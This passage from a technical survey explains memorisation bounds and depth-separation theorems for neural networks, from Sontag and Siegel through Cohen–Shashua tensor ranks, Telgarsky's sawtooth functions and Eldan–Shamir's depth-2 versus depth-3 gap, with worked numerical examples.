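Another lower bound seems to rule out the √n constructions. *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position' Requires (k-1)/2 Parameters* (Sontag, 1997) proves that networks with fewer than about n/2 parameters fail to shatter some sets of n points, and that they still fail when the points in these sets are moved slightly.

Vardi and colleagues avoid the contradiction by assuming a minimum distance δ between points. Siegel (2023), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, worked out how small δ must be for Sontag's obstacle to apply again. If δ is below e^(−cn), for some constant c, then a ReLU network that can fit two-class labels on every set of n points in the unit ball at least δ apart must have at least n/6 parameters.

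Siegel's proof places the points on a fine grid of T positions on a line. It chooses n/2 pairs of neighbouring positions and labels the left point of each pair positive and the right one negative. For large T there are about T^(n/2) ways to choose the pairs, up to factors that do not depend on T. A single network function changes sign a limited number of times, so it fits the labels for only a limited number of choices. To fit every choice, the network must therefore be able to produce on the order of T^(n/2) sign patterns on the grid, but a network with p parameters can produce only on the order of Tᵖ. As T grows, the resulting lower bound on p approaches n/2, which is almost exactly Sontag's figure. A grid spacing of e^(−cn) is already fine enough to give a lower bound of n/6.

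The same thing happens in the packing construction. An address takes log₂ R bits, and R is proportional to 1/δ. If δ is e^(−cn), each address takes order n bits, so √(n·log R) is again of order n.

No stored dataset has distinct points that close together. For n = 50,000, e^(−n) is about 10^(−21,715), while the smallest positive number in the 64-bit format is about 5 × 10^(−324). Two different CIFAR10 images differ by at least one grey level in one pixel. With the cropped images scaled into the unit ball, δ is therefore at least 1/6,183, and the address grows from 45 bits to 54. So the separation condition is mild in practice, much milder than the requirement for thousand-bit weights.

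The least number of parameters is unknown for separations between ordinary and exponentially small. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* proves that W²L must be at least of the order of the smaller of n and log(1/δ) + √(n·log C). If log(1/δ) is √n and there are two labels, this bound is of order √n. The packing construction then takes order n^(3/4) parameters. The construction of Park and colleagues takes order n^(2/3), because log Δ is added to its parameter count instead of multiplying it.

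### Transformers and trained networks

Other architectures have so far followed the same pattern. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved that transformers can memorise a next token for each of n input sequences with order √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors. This is optimal and hardly depends on the length of the sequences. If the transformer must label every token in sequences of length s, the number of parameters becomes order √(sn). The counting argument for weights of bounded length applies here too, so with this few parameters, the weights must again have many digits.

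*Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) reports a less favourable figure for some languages of n elements, which require order n parameters, up to logarithmic factors. Generating intermediate reasoning steps does not lower that order. Like Sontag's theorem, this result concerns only some inputs, so others may need fewer parameters. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* notes that there has been little work on the capacity of convolutional networks.

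All of these theorems concern whether suitable weights exist, and Vardi and colleagues leave open whether standard training could find a fit with far fewer than n parameters. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) studies capacity through training, searching for the smallest transformer that reaches 100% accuracy on a given dataset and the largest dataset that a given transformer can learn perfectly. The paper notes that a poor learning rate or schedule can prevent memorisation even when the model has the capacity, so such measurements can only underestimate what the weights could store.

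## Polynomials and tensors that shallow networks compute only at exponential size

Deeper networks can also represent particular functions over a whole domain with fewer units. This is easiest to prove for networks that multiply, because they compute polynomials, whose terms can be counted exactly. Complexity theorists had similar results for circuits of logic gates by the 1980s. For example, a depth-2 circuit needs exponentially many gates to decide whether the number of 1s among n bits is odd.

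### Counting the terms of a polynomial

Delalleau and Bengio's *Shallow vs. Deep Sum-Product Networks* (2011) extended the idea to real-valued functions. Each unit of a sum-product network either multiplies its inputs or adds them with strictly positive weights. Multiplying out the brackets turns the output into a sum of products of input variables. A network with one hidden layer can therefore compute the same function, using one hidden unit for each product and a sum unit as output, so its size depends on the number of products.

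Their family F has n = 4ⁱ inputs. The first layer multiplies neighbouring inputs in pairs, the next takes weighted sums of neighbouring pairs of results, and the layers alternate in this way until one unit is left. With 16 inputs and every weight equal to 1, the function is

(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄)(x₅x₆ + x₇x₈) + (x₉x₁₀ + x₁₁x₁₂)(x₁₃x₁₄ + x₁₅x₁₆).

Every unit has two inputs, so the network has n − 1 units. A layer of products squares the number of terms in each unit's expansion, because the two factors share no variables, and a layer of sums doubles it. Starting from single variables, the number of terms goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 64, 128 and so on, reaching 2^(√n − 1) at the output unit.

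A shallow network needs a hidden unit for each term of the function. Its output unit must be a sum, because each term contains variables from only one half of the inputs. Suppose the output unit were instead a product of two factors, with x₁ in one of them. Positive weights rule out cancellation, so the other factor cannot contain a variable from the second half, or some term would mix the halves. The last variable must then be in the same factor as x₁, so the other factor cannot contain a variable from the first half either and must be a constant. The hidden units must be products, because sums would add terms with a single variable, and every term of the function has at least two. Each product supplies one term.

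| Inputs n | Units in the deep network | Hidden units a shallow network needs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 8 |
| 64 | 63 | 128 |
| 256 | 255 | 32,768 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | about 2.1 billion |

With 16 inputs, the shallow network has fewer units than the deep one but more connections (40 against 30). The proof relies on the weights being positive only to establish which units are sums and which are products. For a shallow network that sums products, the bound holds with weights of any sign.

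### A second family, and inputs that are only 0 or 1

In family F the depth is tied to the number of inputs. Delalleau and Bengio's family G separates the two. It has n units in every layer except the last, each unit reads all units of the previous layer but one, and the layers alternate between sums and products, i times over, before a final sum. With n = 3 and i = 1 this gives

x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + 3(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃).

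In general the expansion contains every product of degree (n − 1)ⁱ, and a shallow network needs at least (n − 1)ⁱ hidden units, whatever the signs of its weights. For n = 11 and i = 6, that is a million hidden units, compared with 133 units in the deep network. The bound is low because it must also hold for shallow networks whose output unit is a product, which reach degree (n − 1)ⁱ with (n − 1)ⁱ sums. A shallow network whose output unit sums products would need at least one unit for each product of degree one million in 11 variables, or about 3 × 10⁵³ units.

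Both theorems concern exact computation. Delalleau and Bengio leave open whether a much smaller shallow network could approximate the same functions. They also point out that their proofs do not trivially extend to inputs with finitely many values, because two polynomials with different terms can then agree on every input.

The effect can be large. If every input is 0 or 1, then x² = x, so each product of powers reduces to a product of distinct variables. Eleven variables have only 2,047 such products, so a shallow network with 2,047 hidden units matches the family G function above at every 0/1 input, although it needs at least a million to match it over the real numbers. In family F, no variable repeats within a term, so the terms don't simplify in this way. A shallow network that sums products still needs 2^(√n − 1) of them to be correct at all 2ⁿ inputs.

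### Patches, channels and grid tensors

A separation for two special families does not show how often depth helps. Cohen, Sharir and Shashua (2015) raised this objection to the earlier work in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* and answered it for a kind of convolutional network that multiplies.

The input consists of N patches, such as small squares of an image. A representation layer applies the same M functions to each patch. A hidden layer then takes weighted sums of each patch's M numbers, one sum per channel, and a pooling step multiplies each channel's values across patches. The deep network has log₂ N hidden layers and multiplies two neighbouring patches, or groups of patches, at a time. The shallow network has one hidden layer and multiplies across all N patches at once. This network is stronger than the shallow sum-product network because it can add before it multiplies.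 For example, a single channel can compute (x₁ + x₂)(x₃ + x₄), which takes the shallow sum-product network four hidden units.

In *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions*, Cohen and Shashua (2016) compare such networks using lookup tables. They fix M example patches, called templates, and record each network's output on every input of N patches that can be assembled from them. The table has one index per patch, each running from 1 to M. An array with several indices is a tensor, so they call the table the grid tensor. It has M^N entries, which is 10³² for 100 templates and 16 patches.

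### The rank argument

A deep network with 100 channels can compute the function that equals 1 if patch 1 is the same template as patch 2, patch 3 the same as patch 4, and so on through all eight pairs, and 0 otherwise. In the first hidden layer, channel d multiplies two numbers, one for each patch in a pair, and the product is 1 if both patches are template d and 0 otherwise. The next layer adds up the channels, which gives 1 if the pair matches and 0 if it doesn't. The remaining layers multiply the results for the eight pairs.

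We can bound the number of channels a shallow network needs by arranging the grid tensor as a matrix, with a row for each choice of templates for the odd-numbered patches and a column for each choice for the even-numbered ones. For 100 templates and 16 patches, the matrix is 10¹⁶ by 10¹⁶. Each channel of the shallow network multiplies a number that depends only on the odd patches by a number that depends only on the even ones, so its matrix has rank at most 1. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so a shallow network with Z channels has a matrix of rank at most Z. The matrix of the pair-matching function has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so its rank is 10¹⁶, and a shallow network needs at least 10¹⁶ channels to compute it.

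Cohen and colleagues proved that this is the typical case. If r is the smaller of M and the number of channels in the first hidden layer, then for almost every setting of the deep network's weights the rank is at least r^(N/2). A matrix has rank at least R if some R × R block of it has a non-zero determinant, and with product pooling that determinant is a polynomial in the weights. A polynomial that is non-zero at one point is zero only on a set of zero volume, so one setting of the weights with a non-zero determinant, such as the one for pair matching, is enough to prove the bound for almost all settings.

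If a deep network's weights are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability 1 a shallow network can compute the same function only at exponential size. Cohen and Shashua call this complete depth efficiency. With 100 templates, 16 patches and 100 channels per layer, the deep network has about 300,000 parameters, while a shallow network needs 10¹⁶ channels to compute the same function.

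The deep network in this example has four hidden layers. Cohen and colleagues' general theorem implies that, to match it, a network with three hidden layers needs 10⁴ channels in its last hidden layer, a network with two needs 10⁸, and a network with only one needs 10¹⁶. The result also holds when the deep network uses the same weights at every patch, as convolutional networks normally do, and the shallow one can vary them. A shallow network with shared weights is much weaker, because shuffling the patches does not change its output.

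### How far apart the functions are

Unlike Delalleau and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also prove that a shallow network with too few channels cannot approximate the deep network's function arbitrarily well. The proof again uses rank. The squared distance from a matrix to the nearest matrix of rank Z is the sum of the squares of all but its Z largest singular values, which is positive if the matrix has rank greater than Z.

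An error above zero can still be very small. A shallow network that always outputs 0 agrees with the pair-matching function everywhere except on the diagonal, which is one grid point in 10¹⁶. This network would do badly if the test distribution contained many matching pairs, but another shallow network would do well. Each of its channels assigns a random sign to every template at every pair position, gives each patch the sign of its template, and outputs the product of all 16 signs. If every pair matches, the two signs in each pair multiply to 1, so the output is exactly 1. If some pair does not match, the output is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the average over many channels is close to 0. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 channels are enough for some choice of signs to be within 0.1 of the right value at all 10³² grid points. A classifier that only has to decide whether the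 output is above ½ needs only about 600 channels.

So exact computation takes 10¹⁶ channels, while perfect classification over the whole grid takes 600. Other functions that deep networks compute may be much harder to approximate, but the rank theorem gives no lower bound on the approximation error. Eldan and Shamir's theorem gives such a bound for ordinary networks.

### ReLU units and max pooling

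Product pooling is rare in practice. Cohen and Shashua extend the comparison to ReLU units with max pooling, which passes on the largest value. Such a network does not compute a polynomial, but it still has a grid tensor. The output of one shallow channel is the larger of two numbers, the maximum over the odd patches and the maximum over the even ones. Each of these takes at most MN/2 different values, so the channel's matrix has rank at most MN/2, or 800 in the running example. A deep network can still reach rank r^(N/2), so for some weights of the deep network, a shallow network needs at least 10¹⁶/800, or 1.25 × 10¹³, channels to match it.

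The deep network in their proof computes an inverted version of the pair-matching function. It outputs 99 when all eight pairs match and 100 at every other grid point. A shallow network that always outputs 100 is wrong at one grid point in 10¹⁶, and by only 1.

Depth efficiency is also incomplete here. Cohen and Shashua give weights for which the first position's value is larger than the second's at every pooling step, on every grid input. Max pooling then discards everything except the first patch, so a shallow network with one channel can reproduce the result on the grid. Small changes to the weights preserve this order, so such weights occupy a region of positive volume in the weight space, and random weights fall in this region with positive probability.

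That probability seems to shrink as networks get wider. In a simulation with three templates and eight patches, Cohen and Shashua drew 1,000 random networks at each of three widths: 2, 4 and 8 channels. The ranks moved towards the maximum of 81 as the width grew. They argue, without a full proof, that the probability of needing a very large shallow network tends to 1. With average pooling, the shallow ReLU network's matrix has rank at most 2, so there are functions the network cannot compute at any width.

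Cohen and Shashua suggested from this contrast that networks with product pooling could outperform the usual kind, given good training methods. But a larger set of functions is an advantage only if it includes the ones that tasks require. Cohen, Sharir and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions* that a network of practical size can compute only a small fraction of all functions, and that the theorems don't show this fraction to be useful. *Supervised Learning for Non-Sequential Data* (2020) found that raising the rank of a shallow product model did not significantly improve its validation loss on data without a sequential order, which suggests that those tasks do not need exponential rank. This evidence is limited because nobody can train a model of exponential rank and test whether it does better.

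### Covering templates

The lower bounds hold for any choice of templates, because two functions that differ on the grid are different functions. Showing that a shallow network can reproduce a function does require an assumption about the templates, because two functions can agree on the grid and differ elsewhere. Cohen and Shashua assume that the templates are covering, meaning that a function's values off the grid are irrelevant to classification.

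If each patch is a single greyscale pixel, 256 templates cover every possible image. For larger patches, Cohen and Shashua argue that around 100 templates are enough, citing studies in which a mixture of 64 Gaussian distributions captured natural image patches of up to 16 × 16 pixels fairly well. These studies only partly support the argument, because a mixture can fit well with broad, overlapping components, whereas the argument needs narrow ones, so that each patch clearly belongs to one template. It also needs the correct output to stay nearly constant when a patch varies around its template. Cohen and colleagues call the assumption "far more restrictive" than their other one, that the image determines its label, and say it holds only approximately.

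Even with ideal templates, most of the grid doesn't matter in practice, because sixteen familiar patches in random order rarely look like a photograph. The rank argument still counts every arrangement equally.

### A finite set of 10³² points

Zhang and colleagues classed Cohen and Shashua's theorem as a function-space result. But a grid tensor records a function at finitely many points, so the memorisation theorem applies to it. Cohen and Shashua prove a version of that theorem by the same construction: a fully connected depth-2 ReLU network with M^N units can produce any grid tensor. The two results differ here in the number of points. On the full grid of n = 10³² inputs, a shallow network with product pooling can produce any grid tensor with n channels, and it needs at least √n channels for almost all grid tensors that come from a deep network with 100 channels per layer.

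A training set specifies very few entries of the table. A single channel with product pooling can produce a table that is zero everywhere except at one chosen entry, and with ReLU units and max pooling, two channels are enough. A shallow network with product pooling can therefore match a deep network's labels on 50,000 distinct grid inputs with 50,000 channels, one for each input, and output zero on the rest of the grid. It can fit any sample of fewer than 10¹⁶ grid points in the same way, with fewer than the 10¹⁶ channels that the full table requires.

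## Sawtooth functions and the counting of oscillations

The rank arguments for tensor networks show that a shallow network of modest size cannot represent certain deep ones exactly, but it may still approximate them closely. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) gives a function of one variable that small shallow ReLU networks cannot even approximate, and proves this by counting line segments.

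### The tent map

Three ReLU units form the tent map

T(x) = 2·max(x, 0) − 4·max(x − ½, 0) + 2·max(x − 1, 0),

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, falls back to 0 at x = 1 and is zero everywhere else.

As x moves from 0 to ½, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) goes up and down once. As x moves from ½ to 1, T(x) falls from 1 to 0, and T(T(x)) goes up and down again. The graph of T(T(x)) is therefore two tents, each half as wide as the original. Each further composition doubles the number of tents, so the k-fold composition Tᵏ has 2^(k−1) tents of height 1. Between 0 and 1 its graph is a sawtooth of 2ᵏ line segments, with slopes alternating between 2ᵏ and −2ᵏ. At the point i/2ᵏ its value is 0 if i is even and 1 if i is odd. For example, T takes 5/8 to 3/4, then to 1/2, then to 1, so T³(5/8) = 1.

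A deep network computes Tᵏ by stacking k copies of the tent, which takes k hidden layers of three units each. The tent maps inputs between 0 and 1 to outputs in the same range, so for these inputs the third unit of each copy outputs zero, and two units per layer are enough.

### Adding pieces and multiplying them

A sum of two piecewise linear functions can bend only where one of them bends, so if they have s and t linear pieces, the sum has at most s + t. Their composition can have as many as s·t pieces, because the inner function is linear on each of its t pieces, and its output there may pass over all s pieces of the outer function. The tent map reaches this limit on the interval from 0 to 1, so each further composition with it doubles the number of pieces.

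In a network with a single input and one hidden layer of m units, each unit adds at most one bend to the output, so the output has at most m + 1 pieces. Each unit in a second hidden layer of width w can add one bend to every existing piece, which multiplies the number of pieces by at most w + 1. Hidden layers of widths w₁, …, w_L therefore give at most (w₁ + 1)·…·(w_L + 1) pieces.

### Alternating points

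Telgarsky's test problem has n = 2ᵏ points, i/2ᵏ for i from 0 to n − 1. The label is 0 for even i and 1 for odd i. A network assigns class 1 when its output is at least ½ and class 0 otherwise. Tᵏ classifies every point correctly.

A function with few pieces mislabels many points. On a straight piece, the output can cross ½ at most once. Telgarsky also allows a jump at the end of each piece, so that the count covers discontinuous functions. A function with t pieces therefore changes class at most 2t − 1 times and divides the points into at most 2t groups, each assigned a single class. Groups of one or two points contain at most 4t points altogether, so at least n − 4t points lie in groups of three or more. Because the true labels alternate, the function mislabels at least a third of the points in these larger groups, and its error is at least (n − 4t)/(3n).

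By Telgarsky's count, a ReLU network with l layers of at most m units has at most (2m)^l pieces, a slightly looser bound than the product above. Substituting this bound for t gives the 2015 theorem. Let k, l and m be positive integers with m ≤ 2^((k−3)/l − 1). Then there are 2ᵏ labelled points in [0, 1] that some ReLU network with 2k layers of at most two units classifies without error, while every ReLU network with l layers of at most m units misclassifies at least 1/6 of them.

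The deep network has 2k layers because Telgarsky writes the tent as max(2·max(x, 0) − 4·max(x − ½, 0), 0), which takes two layers, with two units in the first and one in the second. The network repeats these three units k times, so a recurrent network with three distinct units also achieves zero error.

The theorem concerns a finite set of points with fixed labels and holds regardless of the networks' values at other points, so it can be compared directly with memorisation results.

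### The case of 1,024 points

For k = 10, the deep network uses ten tents, or 30 ReLU units. The labels change 1,023 times from left to right, so a network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 pieces, and therefore at least 1,022 units, to reach zero error. Yun and colleagues proved the same lower bound, n − 2 units, for exact fits. By the memorisation theorem, 1,024 units are enough.

So the lower bound from depth separation and the upper bound from memorisation differ by two units. With its thresholds at the points, the memorising network computes T¹⁰ exactly from 0 to the last point, 1,023/1,024. After that, its output keeps rising, while T¹⁰ returns to zero.

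Allowing a few errors does not help the shallow network much. Its output is continuous, so its m + 1 pieces divide the points into at most m + 2 groups of consecutive points that receive the same label. A group of j points contains at least (j − 1)/2 errors, so the network makes at least 511 − m/2 errors in total. With 100 hidden units it gets at least 461 of the 1,024 points wrong, and with 500 it gets at least 261 wrong. The general theorem is much looser here, since for two layers it proves an error rate of at least 1/6 only for networks with up to five units per layer, whereas this count proves it for up to 680 hidden units.

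Each tent, by contrast, roughly halves the number of distinct points. The first one sends i/1,024 and (1,024 − i)/1,024 to the same place, and these two points always have the same label, because i and 1,024 − i are both even or both odd. The labels still alternate, but the points are now 1/512 apart. After ten tents, every point with label 0 is at 0 and every point with label 1 is at 1.

Networks of intermediate depth can also compute T¹⁰, for instance as T⁵ applied to T⁵. Between 0 and 1, T⁵ has 32 segments, which one layer of 32 units can produce.

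| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Total units | Fewest units that the piece count allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,022 |
| 2 | 32 | 64 | 62 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 15 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 10 |

The second hidden layer gives most of the saving, reducing the number of units from about n to about 2√n. In general, L hidden layers need about L·n^(1/L) units. The gap between one layer and ten is large, but the number of units needed at one fixed depth is only a power of the number needed at any other. As *Every Layer Counts* (2026) describes, sawtooth constructions therefore separate fixed depth from growing depth but give no exponential gap between two fixed depths.

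### From points to the whole cube

In 2016 Telgarsky extended the argument to average error over a continuous domain. For any k ≥ 1 and any number of inputs d, there is a function f that a ReLU network computes with 2k³ + 8 layers, 3k³ + 12 units and 4 + d distinct parameters. Every ReLU network g with at most k layers and at most 2ᵏ units has an average error |f(x) − g(x)| of at least 1/64 over the cube [0, 1]ᵈ.

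The function f is the tent map composed k³ + 4 times and applied to the first coordinate alone. Its graph crosses the level ½ about 2^(k³+4) times, and between crossings it forms triangles of height ½, alternately above and below that level. Along the first coordinate, g has at most a quarter as many intervals on which it stays on one side of ½. On many of the triangles, g therefore stays on the opposite side of ½ from f, and the area between the two functions is at least the area of the triangle. Adding these areas gives the bound. For d inputs, we fix the other coordinates, count along the first, and average over the fixed values. Mukherjee and Talukdar note that the separation already appears in one dimension, so it does not come from high-dimensional geometry.

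A network that always outputs ½ has an average error of exactly ¼. The theorem rules out good approximation by small shallow networks, but its lower bound on their error is well below ¼.

The triangles must also have equal areas. The parabola 4x(1 − x) rises and falls like a tent, and composing it k times gives as many peaks as Tᵏ, but the peaks crowd together near 0 and 1. Telgarsky remarks in the lecture notes that with this function the constant would shrink as the depth grows. The spacing of the peaks doesn't matter if we only count mistakes on suitably placed points. The 2016 paper has a theorem of this kind for 2ᵏ + 1 points and any function with a single peak of height 1 between two zeros. A classifier that divides the line into at most 2^(k−2) stretches of constant class disagrees with the k-fold composition of the peaked function on at least a quarter of the points.

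The exponential advantage appears only when k is large enough. At k = 10, the deep network has 2,008 layers and 3,012 units, and the theorem only excludes networks with at most 1,024 units. This limit first exceeds the deep network's number of units at k = 13. For ReLU networks alone, the lecture notes give a better version, in which the deep network has 2L² + 4 layers and 3L² + 6 units, and any network with at most L layers and 2^L units approximates it with an average error of at least 1/32. For L = 20, the deep network has 804 layers and 1,206 units, and no network with 20 layers and a million units can approximate it with an average error below 1/32.

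### Other gates and decision trees

The cubes in the 2016 theorem arise because it covers all semi-algebraic gates. Such a gate divides its input space into regions using polynomial inequalities and outputs a polynomial in each region. Besides ReLU, examples include threshold units, products, and the maximum used in pooling. Three numbers describe a gate: t, the number of polynomials that define the regions; α, their highest degree; and β, the highest degree of the output. For ReLU all three are 1. For the maximum of r inputs, t is r(r − 1). Networks with at most k layers and at most 2ᵏ/(tαβ) gates cannot closely approximate the same target f.

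Gates that multiply their inputs change the count because a curved piece can cross the level ½ several times. One such gate can compute 4x(1 − x), and composing k of them gives a function that oscillates as often as Tᵏ. Degrees multiply from layer to layer, so the target must oscillate more often to exceed what shallow networks of these gates can produce, and this requires composing k³ tent maps instead of k².

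Logistic and hyperbolic tangent units are not semi-algebraic, so the theorem does not apply to them. Telgarsky cites an earlier argument for sigmoid networks by Schmitt (2000), which also used the map 4x(1 − x), but the available bounds on VC dimension were too loose for it to give an exponential separation.

Decision trees do worse than shallow networks because they don't compose functions. A decision tree tests a weighted sum of the inputs at each node and ends in a constant, so a tree with s nodes has at most s pieces along a line. Boosting sums many trees, which only adds their piece counts. The 2016 theorem gives the same lower bound of 1/64 on the error of any such sum with up to 2^(k³) nodes in total. At k = 3, the target is a network of 93 units, and a boosted ensemble of 134 million nodes cannot approximate it with error below 1/64. For three-layer networks, the same theorem rules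 out only those with up to eight units, mostly because it is loose for small k. The piece count implies that a network with two hidden layers needs about 92,700 units to compute this target exactly. On the 1,024 alternating points, an ensemble of one-split trees, called stumps, needs 1,023 trees for zero error, one for each change of label.

### The price in slope

The function Tᵏ has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 2ᵏ, which is 1,024 for k = 10 and over a million for k = 20. Any function that equals 0 and 1 at neighbouring points 2⁻ᵏ apart is at least this steep, whatever its depth, including the memorising network with one hidden layer. Scaling the output towards ½ would make the function flatter without changing any class, but it would bring the outputs at the labelled points closer to the threshold in the same proportion.

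Telgarsky warned in 2015 that analysing generalisation through Lipschitz constants can for this reason "inadvertently erase the benefits of depth". An analysis through VC dimension preserves those benefits, since VC dimension grows only polynomially with network size and the deep network is small.

In the deep network, each tent doubles the steepness, and the oscillations depend on this growth. Suppose we scale the tent down to a·T with a at most ½. The output of the first copy then never exceeds ½, so the second copy receives inputs only on its rising side, where it rescales the single tent without adding another. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, use this example to argue that the benefit comes from repeated rescaling across layers. They also prove that the complexity of Tᵏ, measured by the size of the weights, is exponential in k at every depth.

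The final output does not have to be steep, however. In a construction that Telgarsky's lecture notes trace to several researchers around 2016, we subtract ever smaller sawtooths from x:

x − T(x)/4 − T²(x)/16 − … − Tⁱ(x)/4ⁱ.

This function equals x² at every multiple of 2⁻ⁱ between 0 and 1, joins those values by straight lines, and differs from x² by at most 4^−(i+1). With i = 10, a deep network of 40 units approximates x² to within 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. A straight segment over an interval of length ℓ can stay within ε of x² only if ℓ² is at most 8ε, so a network with one hidden layer needs at least 724 units for the same accuracy. The slope of the deep network's output never exceeds 2. Networks that approximate squares can be used to approximate products and smooth functions, so sawtooths are useful for more than oscillating targets.

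### One labelling among many

For each k, these theorems give one labelling that shallow networks need many units to fit but deep networks can fit with few. Labellings that require many units in a shallow network are common. If we label the 1,024 points by coin tosses, the label changes about 511 times from left to right, so a network with one hidden layer typically needs about 510 units for zero error.

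A small deep architecture can produce only a small fraction of the possible labellings of a large sample. For example, a network with 20 hidden layers of three units has 237 parameters. On 2²⁰ points, about a million, the bound of Bartlett and colleagues implies that this architecture can produce at most about 2^139,000 of the 2^1,048,576 possible labellings, whatever its weights. Telgarsky makes the same point in the 2016 paper.

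The alternating labelling is also hard because the input is a single real number. The label of i/2ᵏ is the last binary digit of i, so a network that received the k digits as separate inputs could copy the last one with no hidden layer. A network that receives only the real number has to work through the digits, and each tent processes one of them. This is similar to the bit extraction that lets deep networks memorise with few parameters.

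A separation for inputs that are already binary therefore needs a different target. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, use a product of n factors, one for each input bit. The i-th factor is 1 if bit i is 0 and the square root of the i-th prime if bit i is 1. With three bits, the eight possible outputs are 1, √2, √3, √5, √6, √10, √15 and √30. A ReLU network of depth n + 1 and constant width computes the product exactly by multiplying in one factor per layer. Any ReLU network of depth D and width w that computes it exactly must have w^D of at least order 2ⁿ.

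Their proof counts paths through the network, whereas Telgarsky's counts pieces. On a binary input, each path from the inputs to the output contributes either the product of its weights or nothing, so every output is a sum of numbers from the same set, which has on the order of w^D members. The target's 2ⁿ outputs are linearly independent over the rationals, so this set must have at least 2ⁿ members.

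Their lower bound holds only for exact computation. Krishnan and Mossel point out that constant-depth threshold circuits can compute the first N binary digits of the product with a number of gates polynomial in n and N. The sawtooth bound also covers approximation, since it applies to every network with average error below 1/64.

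## Separating networks that differ by a single layer

Sawtooth functions give an exponential gap only when the depth of the better network grows with the complexity of the target. Eldan and Shamir proved an exponential gap between networks of depth 2 and depth 3, using a target that depends on many input variables. Later separations of this kind use better-behaved input distributions or greater depths, but each is weaker in some other respect.

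### The theorem

For every number of inputs d above some constant, there are a probability distribution μ on d-dimensional space and a target g with values between −2 and 2 such that:

- some depth-3 network of width C·d^(19/4) computes g;
- every depth-2 network f of width at most c·e^(cd) has an expected squared error, E(f(x) − g(x))², of at least c.

The positive constants c and C do not depend on d. The target is zero outside a ball of radius C√d and is nearly radial, meaning it depends almost entirely on the length of x.

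The theorem does not limit the weights of the depth-2 network, and it restricts the activation only slightly, by requiring that it grow no faster than some power of its input. The lower bound holds even if every hidden unit has its own activation function, chosen to suit the target function. For the depth-3 network, the activation must also be able to approximate functions of one variable efficiently, as ReLU, logistic and threshold units can.

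For d = 100, the polynomial width d^(19/4) is about 3.2 billion, before multiplying by the constant C. If c were 1/10 and C were 1, e^(cd) would exceed d^(19/4) only once d reached about 265. The theorem therefore describes how the required width grows with d and gives no guarantee for networks of ordinary size.

### Ridges and tubes

A depth-3 network can approximate any radial function in two steps. Its first hidden layer approximates the square of each coordinate of the input x, and these squares sum to the squared length of x. Its second hidden layer then applies a function of one variable to that sum.

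A depth-2 network computes a sum of ridges, one for each hidden unit. Each ridge is a function of ⟨w, x⟩, so it stays constant when x moves within the d − 1 dimensions perpendicular to w. The Fourier transform writes a function as a combination of waves, each with a frequency vector that points in the direction in which the wave oscillates and whose length is the number of oscillations per unit of distance. All the waves in a ridge oscillate along w, so the transform of a depth-2 network with k hidden units is zero outside k lines through the origin, whereas the transform of a radial function is spread evenly over all directions.

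To turn this into a bound on the error, Eldan and Shamir give μ a density of the form φ², so that

E(f − g)² = ∫ (fφ − gφ)².

The Fourier transform preserves integrals of squares, so the error also equals the squared distance between the transforms of fφ and gφ. Multiplying f by φ blurs the transform of f, and the shape of the blur is the transform of φ. φ is chosen so that its transform is 1 inside a ball of volume 1 around the origin and 0 outside. The blur then thickens each of the k lines into a tube of radius R, the radius of the ball, and the transform of fφ is exactly zero outside the tubes. Larger weights increase this transform inside the tubes but leave it at zero outside, so the theorem needs no limit on the weights.

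In high dimensions, the tubes cover almost none of a large sphere. A point on the sphere of radius 2R lies in the tube around w only if its direction is within 30 degrees of w or −w. The tube therefore covers 13% of the sphere in three dimensions, but only about 1.5 × 10⁻³¹ of it in 100 dimensions. Even 10²⁹ tubes cover less than 2% of the sphere in 100 dimensions, and a smaller share of any larger sphere.

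Now suppose that gφ is radial and that a constant share of its squared mass lies at frequencies above 2R. This mass is spread evenly over each sphere, so unless k is exponential in d, nearly all of it lies outside the tubes. Because the network contributes nothing there, all the mass outside the tubes counts towards the error, and the error stays above a constant.

### A radial target with high frequencies

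Eldan and Shamir construct such a target from the points whose length lies between α√d and 2α√d, for a large constant α. They cut this region into on the order of d² thin shells. The target is 0 on shells where φ comes close to zero, and either +1 or −1 on each of the others. A thin shell has sharp edges, and at least half of the squared mass of its Fourier transform lies at frequencies above 2R. After multiplication by φ, at least a quarter still lies above 2R.

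The high-frequency parts of different shells could cancel each other in the sum. With random signs, the cross terms between shells average to zero, and the average high-frequency mass of the sum is at least a quarter of the total. Some choice of signs must therefore give at least this average, although the proof does not give a specific one.

Since ReLU networks are continuous, the final target g replaces each jump at the edge of a shell with a steep slope. This changes the function very little under μ. The slope of g is polynomial in d, whereas the slope of a sawtooth is exponential in the number of tents.

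### What the distribution contributes

Eldan and Shamir chose μ to suit their proof, and it is far from any distribution that data would follow. Their formula for φ implies that the probability of an input longer than r falls only in proportion to 1/r, so the average length is infinite. For d = 100, about 1% of inputs are longer than 200 and about 0.1% are longer than 2,000.

Because of these rare long inputs, a depth-2 ReLU network can have a finite expected squared error only if its growth cancels in every direction. Far from the origin, such a network grows linearly along each ray or levels off. If it grows at all, its square grows like r² while the density of lengths falls like 1/r², so its expected squared error is infinite.

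Cutting off the tail of μ would therefore weaken the argument. As *Every Layer Counts* points out, a network with very large weights could have all of its error in the tail. The proof does not rule out that such a network approximates the target well on the remaining inputs.

### The sphere and the Gaussian distribution

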